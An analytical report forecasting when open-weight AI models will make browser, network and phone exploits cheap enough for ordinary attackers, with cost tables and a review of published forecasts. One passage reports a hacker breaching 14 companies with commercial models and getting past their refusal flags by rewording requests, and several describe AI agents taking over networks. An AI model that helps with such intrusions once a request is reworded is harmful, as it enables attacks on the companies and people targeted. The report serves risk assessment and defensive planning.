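For software with weaker defences, the date has probably passed. GLM-5.3 found and used an unpublished flaw in Firefox as part of Epoch's attacks, and many widely used programs are easier to attack than a browser. The date is uncertain because finding one missing piece of a chain doesn't show that a model can find every piece, and the cost of finding them all with an open-weight model is unknown.

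Ordinary attackers can already exploit disclosed flaws in exposed servers. The PaperCut campaign showed this in August 2026, but an earlier case shows it was possible by June at the latest. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, June 2026) describes a lone hacker who broke into at least 14 companies using Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker gave vague instructions, and the models researched exposed services, wrote exploits and collected data. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request as a violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got around each flag by rewording the request. Both models were sold to the public, so this attacker didn't need to wait for an open-weight model.

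Weakly defended networks have also met the test, because the PaperCut agents took full control of 12 of them. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so the date of a success on one of them is not a suitable starting date for the formula when the target is a company that watches its network around the clock.

Phones have no suitable starting date either, because neither Anthropic's Android attack nor its Safari attack was a silent, remote compromise. The Android attack copied data from a locked phone, but the attacker had to hold the phone and connect to it by USB. *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (Ticong, 2026) identifies the phone as a Pixel 9. The Safari attack let a website read data from other sites where the visitor was logged in, such as an email or bank account, but it required a visit to a malicious page and stopped well short of taking over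 the phone. Apple fixed the Safari flaws on iPhones and iPads on June 29.

The dates depend on when somebody demonstrates a silent takeover of an up-to-date phone, which could happen next month or in five years, so the projection can give only conditional estimates. If the demonstration happens on January 1, 2027, and the first open-weight model to match it costs $500,000 per success, an ordinary attacker could afford the attack between December 2028 and February 2030. If that model costs $10,000 per success, the date would be between June and September 2027.

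| Target | When $10,000 is enough |
|---|---|
| Disclosed flaw in an exposed server | Passed by June 2026 |
| Firefox attack from a published fix | October 2026 with a free setup and the old price; around September 2027 to March 2028 for someone starting alone |
| Chrome attack from a published fix | March 2027 to May 2028 |
| New flaw, with an exploit, in less defended software | Probably passed by October 2026 |
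| New flaw, with an exploit, in a leading browser | March 2027 to May 2028 |
| Control of a weakly defended network | Passed by September 2026 |
| Control of a closely watched network | No date |
| Silent compromise of an up-to-date phone | No date |

### Would April's data have predicted GLM-5.3?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. If someone had used the formula that day to predict when an open-weight model would match it, the forecast would have been October 2026 to February 2027. This assumes the lag of 6 to 10 months that AISI had found in internal tests of models from 2025, although AISI didn't publish that figure until July. GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, about six weeks before the start of the forecast range.

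Other estimates from the time would have missed in the same direction. In June, former White House AI adviser David Sacks put America's lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Applied to Mythos Preview, that lead gives a range of October 2026 to January 2027, though Sacks was talking about AI in general, not hacking.

AISI's newer estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag would have given a range of August 7 to November 7, which includes the actual date, though AISI had cautioned against applying that lag to Mythos Preview. Shortly before GLM-5.3 appeared, Epoch AI still said, correctly, that open-weight models couldn't hack at Mythos's level, but that stopped being true within weeks.

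A forecast based on the long-term trend would have been much less accurate. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend in closed models, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If open-weight models had followed that trend 6 to 10 months behind closed models, they would have taken 13 to 17 months to match Mythos Preview. The forecast would then have been May to September 2027, at least eight months too late. Z.ai did not have to follow the trend, because once one developer has made such a jump, others can train their models to match it.

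These comparisons treat GLM-5.3 as a match for Mythos Preview, but it was only nearly as good at building browser exploits. On Barry's broader index, it matched only closed models older than Mythos Preview. By that standard, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview as of August, and a forecast of October 2026 to February 2027 could still be right. The formula works best for a specific task, because "as good as Mythos Preview" can mean several things with different dates.

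Attacks on networks provide another rough check on the projection. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Adding eight months gives December 2026. The PaperCut agents took over their first real network on August 31, using a DeepSeek model less capable than GLM-5.3. The projected date was more than three months too late because the real networks were easier than the simulated ones. Attackers can choose weak victims, so a projection from a hard test will tend to be late for the easiest real targets.

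Both checks test only the lag. The formula takes the date of the first demonstration as given, and nobody would have predicted that date well from trends. Around March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude wasn't yet writing exploit chains that could escape a browser's defences, and Mythos Preview arrived within weeks. AISI's estimates of how fast hacking ability was growing also missed the jump.

The cost term needs a separate test. Someone could repeat Epoch's Firefox attacks in late April 2027, using the cheapest open-weight model that works at that time. Assuming Firefox has become no harder to attack, an exploit should cost about $280 if g is 13 and about $450 if g is 5. A much higher price would mean that defenders were keeping up, or that the estimates of g don't apply to hacking.

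### Which inputs move the dates most?

The starting case for the Chrome projection assumes a demonstration in October 2026, followed by the first capable open-weight model after a six-month lag. It assumes that exploitation costs $40,000 on that model, that this cost falls 13-fold each year, and that the attacker has a budget of $10,000. The projected date is then November 2027. Each row below changes one input to show how much it matters.

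| Change | New date | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of 64 days | July 2027 | 4 months earlier |
| Lag of 10 months | March 2028 | 4 months later |
| Cost falls 75-fold a year | August 2027 | 3 months earlier |
| Cost falls 5-fold a year | March 2028 | 4 months later |
| First cost is $10,000 or less | April 2027 | 6 months earlier |
| First cost is $400,000 | October 2028 | 11 months later |
| Attacker also pays $100,000 for setup | May 2028 | 6 months later |
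| Defenders make Chrome four times as costly to attack each year | June 2028 | 8 months later |

The 64-day lag is Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro's general ability. It may be far too short for hacking, but correcting it would move the date by only four months. Doubling or halving the rate at which costs fall moves the date by about the same amount or less. C causes the largest shifts because estimates of it differ so widely. A tenfold error in C moves the date by about 11 months if g is 13, or 17 months if g is 5.

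A larger budget has the same effect as a lower cost, since only their ratio matters. A group with $100,000 could therefore afford the Chrome attack as soon as the open-weight model arrives, 6.5 months before an ordinary attacker. Someone with $1,000 would have to wait until October 2028.

Defenders can do the most to change the last row. Google says that in early 2026 it built a system that uses its Gemini model to look for flaws throughout Chrome. The system found a flaw more than 13 years old that would have let an attacker get past one of the browser's main defences and read local files. By October 20, Google had also fixed 62 flaws reported by Anthropic, including 13 that let an attacker escape a sandbox. Each fix removes a flaw that could have formed part of a chain, but nobody knows how many such flaws remain, so the fourfold figure is only an illustration.

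For a target that nobody has yet demonstrated, the projected date depends most on when the first demonstration happens. Each year of delay in that demonstration makes the projected date a year later, and the delay has no upper limit. For Firefox, which the model can already exploit, setup cost matters most. Whether someone publishes a working harness therefore affects the Firefox date more than a year of falling prices does.

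### How have published forecasts done?

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made one of the clearest official forecasts in a May 2025 assessment of AI threats up to 2027. It judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would need to stay involved. The forecast held up well for most of the period. In August 2026, the PaperCut attacker stepped in repeatedly, and XBOW's experts were still directing their agents.

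Google's report of exploit_agent came six weeks before the deadline. Arghire (2026), in *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*, reports that both state groups and criminals are adopting multi-agent systems. If Google is right that no human took part in the intrusion, and if attacks on ordinary websites count as advanced, the event the NCSC called unlikely has happened. But "unlikely" in British intelligence assessments means a probability of roughly 25% to 35%, so the forecast was at worst a small miss.

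On June 22, 2026, leaders from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that the world was only months away from AI dramatically accelerating cyber threats. The PaperCut campaign began ten weeks later, and Google counted twice as many zero-days in use in August as in an average month earlier in the year. The warning's timing looks good, but it was a fairly safe prediction because the lone hacker in Uren's newsletter had already used AI to break into companies. "Dramatically" is also too vague to score. The warning was right if it meant that familiar crime would become faster and larger in scale, but widespread disruption hadn't happened by early December.

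In April, Anthropic forecast that abilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread, possibly to people who wouldn't use them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. The first part came true in under five months. In September, Fasano and colleagues announced that such models "have now arrived". Anthropic is judging its own forecast there, but CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 supports the claim. No outcome can prove the second part wrong, because it was only that the consequences "could" be severe.

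*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects several bolder reactions from April. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos Preview. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, predicted "chaos" because attackers would have new exploits for nearly all software. Since August, criminals have been able to download a model that builds browser exploits almost as well as Mythos Preview. The damage over the next three months was serious for the victims, but much smaller than either comment suggests. This may be partly because defenders had used the five months before the model became available to fix flaws, in which case the comments could have been right about an open release in April.

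Sceptics have also had to adjust. In June, Uren wrote that open-weight models were already speeding up experts' work, but that attackers couldn't yet simply ask one to run a completely automated campaign. Two months later, the PaperCut campaign came close to full automation, with only occasional human direction. Uren was right at the time and had expected open-weight models to keep improving, but by September the remark could no longer be read as a lasting limit.

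Sanabria wrote in mid-September that the use of zero-days had not visibly increased, because attackers still had plenty of old flaws to exploit. Google's figures for August later pointed to an increase, though its cause is unclear. Sanabria also predicted that criminals would adopt AI quickly once it could do the whole job and save them effort, and that prediction looks better so far.

Lambert makes the strongest sceptical forecast because it includes a test that could prove it wrong. In early October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert argued that an open-weight Mythos Preview in April would have been more or less fine and would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk". Lambert wrote that people who expected open-weight models to cause unprecedented harm by crippling critical systems had made a testable prediction and were likely to be wrong.

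A run of serious flaws followed, including PHP2Shell and one in the software-development platform GitLab, which some people called "Black October". On October 30, Lambert revisited the argument and stood by most of it, but admitted being nervous and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. Lambert now thought the software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable expense, and would probably manage it.

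The evidence up to early December favours Lambert's version. PHP2Shell did not lead to mass break-ins, and the PaperCut campaign reached 440 servers, compared with at least 200,000 computers for WannaCry. No public evidence ties Black October specifically to open-weight models. The PaperCut attacker used a weaker model than GLM-5.3, which suggests that criminals don't need the best open-weight model and that the effects of the best one have barely started to show.

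But three months is a short test, because criminals took years to make full use of Cobalt Strike. If attackers need time to build setups around GLM-5.3, the worst effects could come well into 2027. An attack on WannaCry's scale that investigators traced to an open-weight model would be strong evidence against Lambert's view. If no such attack had happened by the end of August 2027, a year after the weights came out, the predictions of disaster would look much weaker.

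A longer-range forecast, from a September 2026 essay on jyn.dev, is that Z.ai will have a model as capable as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within a year, bringing a high risk of successful attacks on public and private infrastructure. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, so matching Astra would be a large step. The essay puts the usual lag at three to six months, which makes a year a cautious estimate. The formula's lag of five to eight months, counted from September 2026, gives February to May 2027. If no open-weight model builds exploits as well as Astra by September 2027, both the essay and the formula will have been too early.
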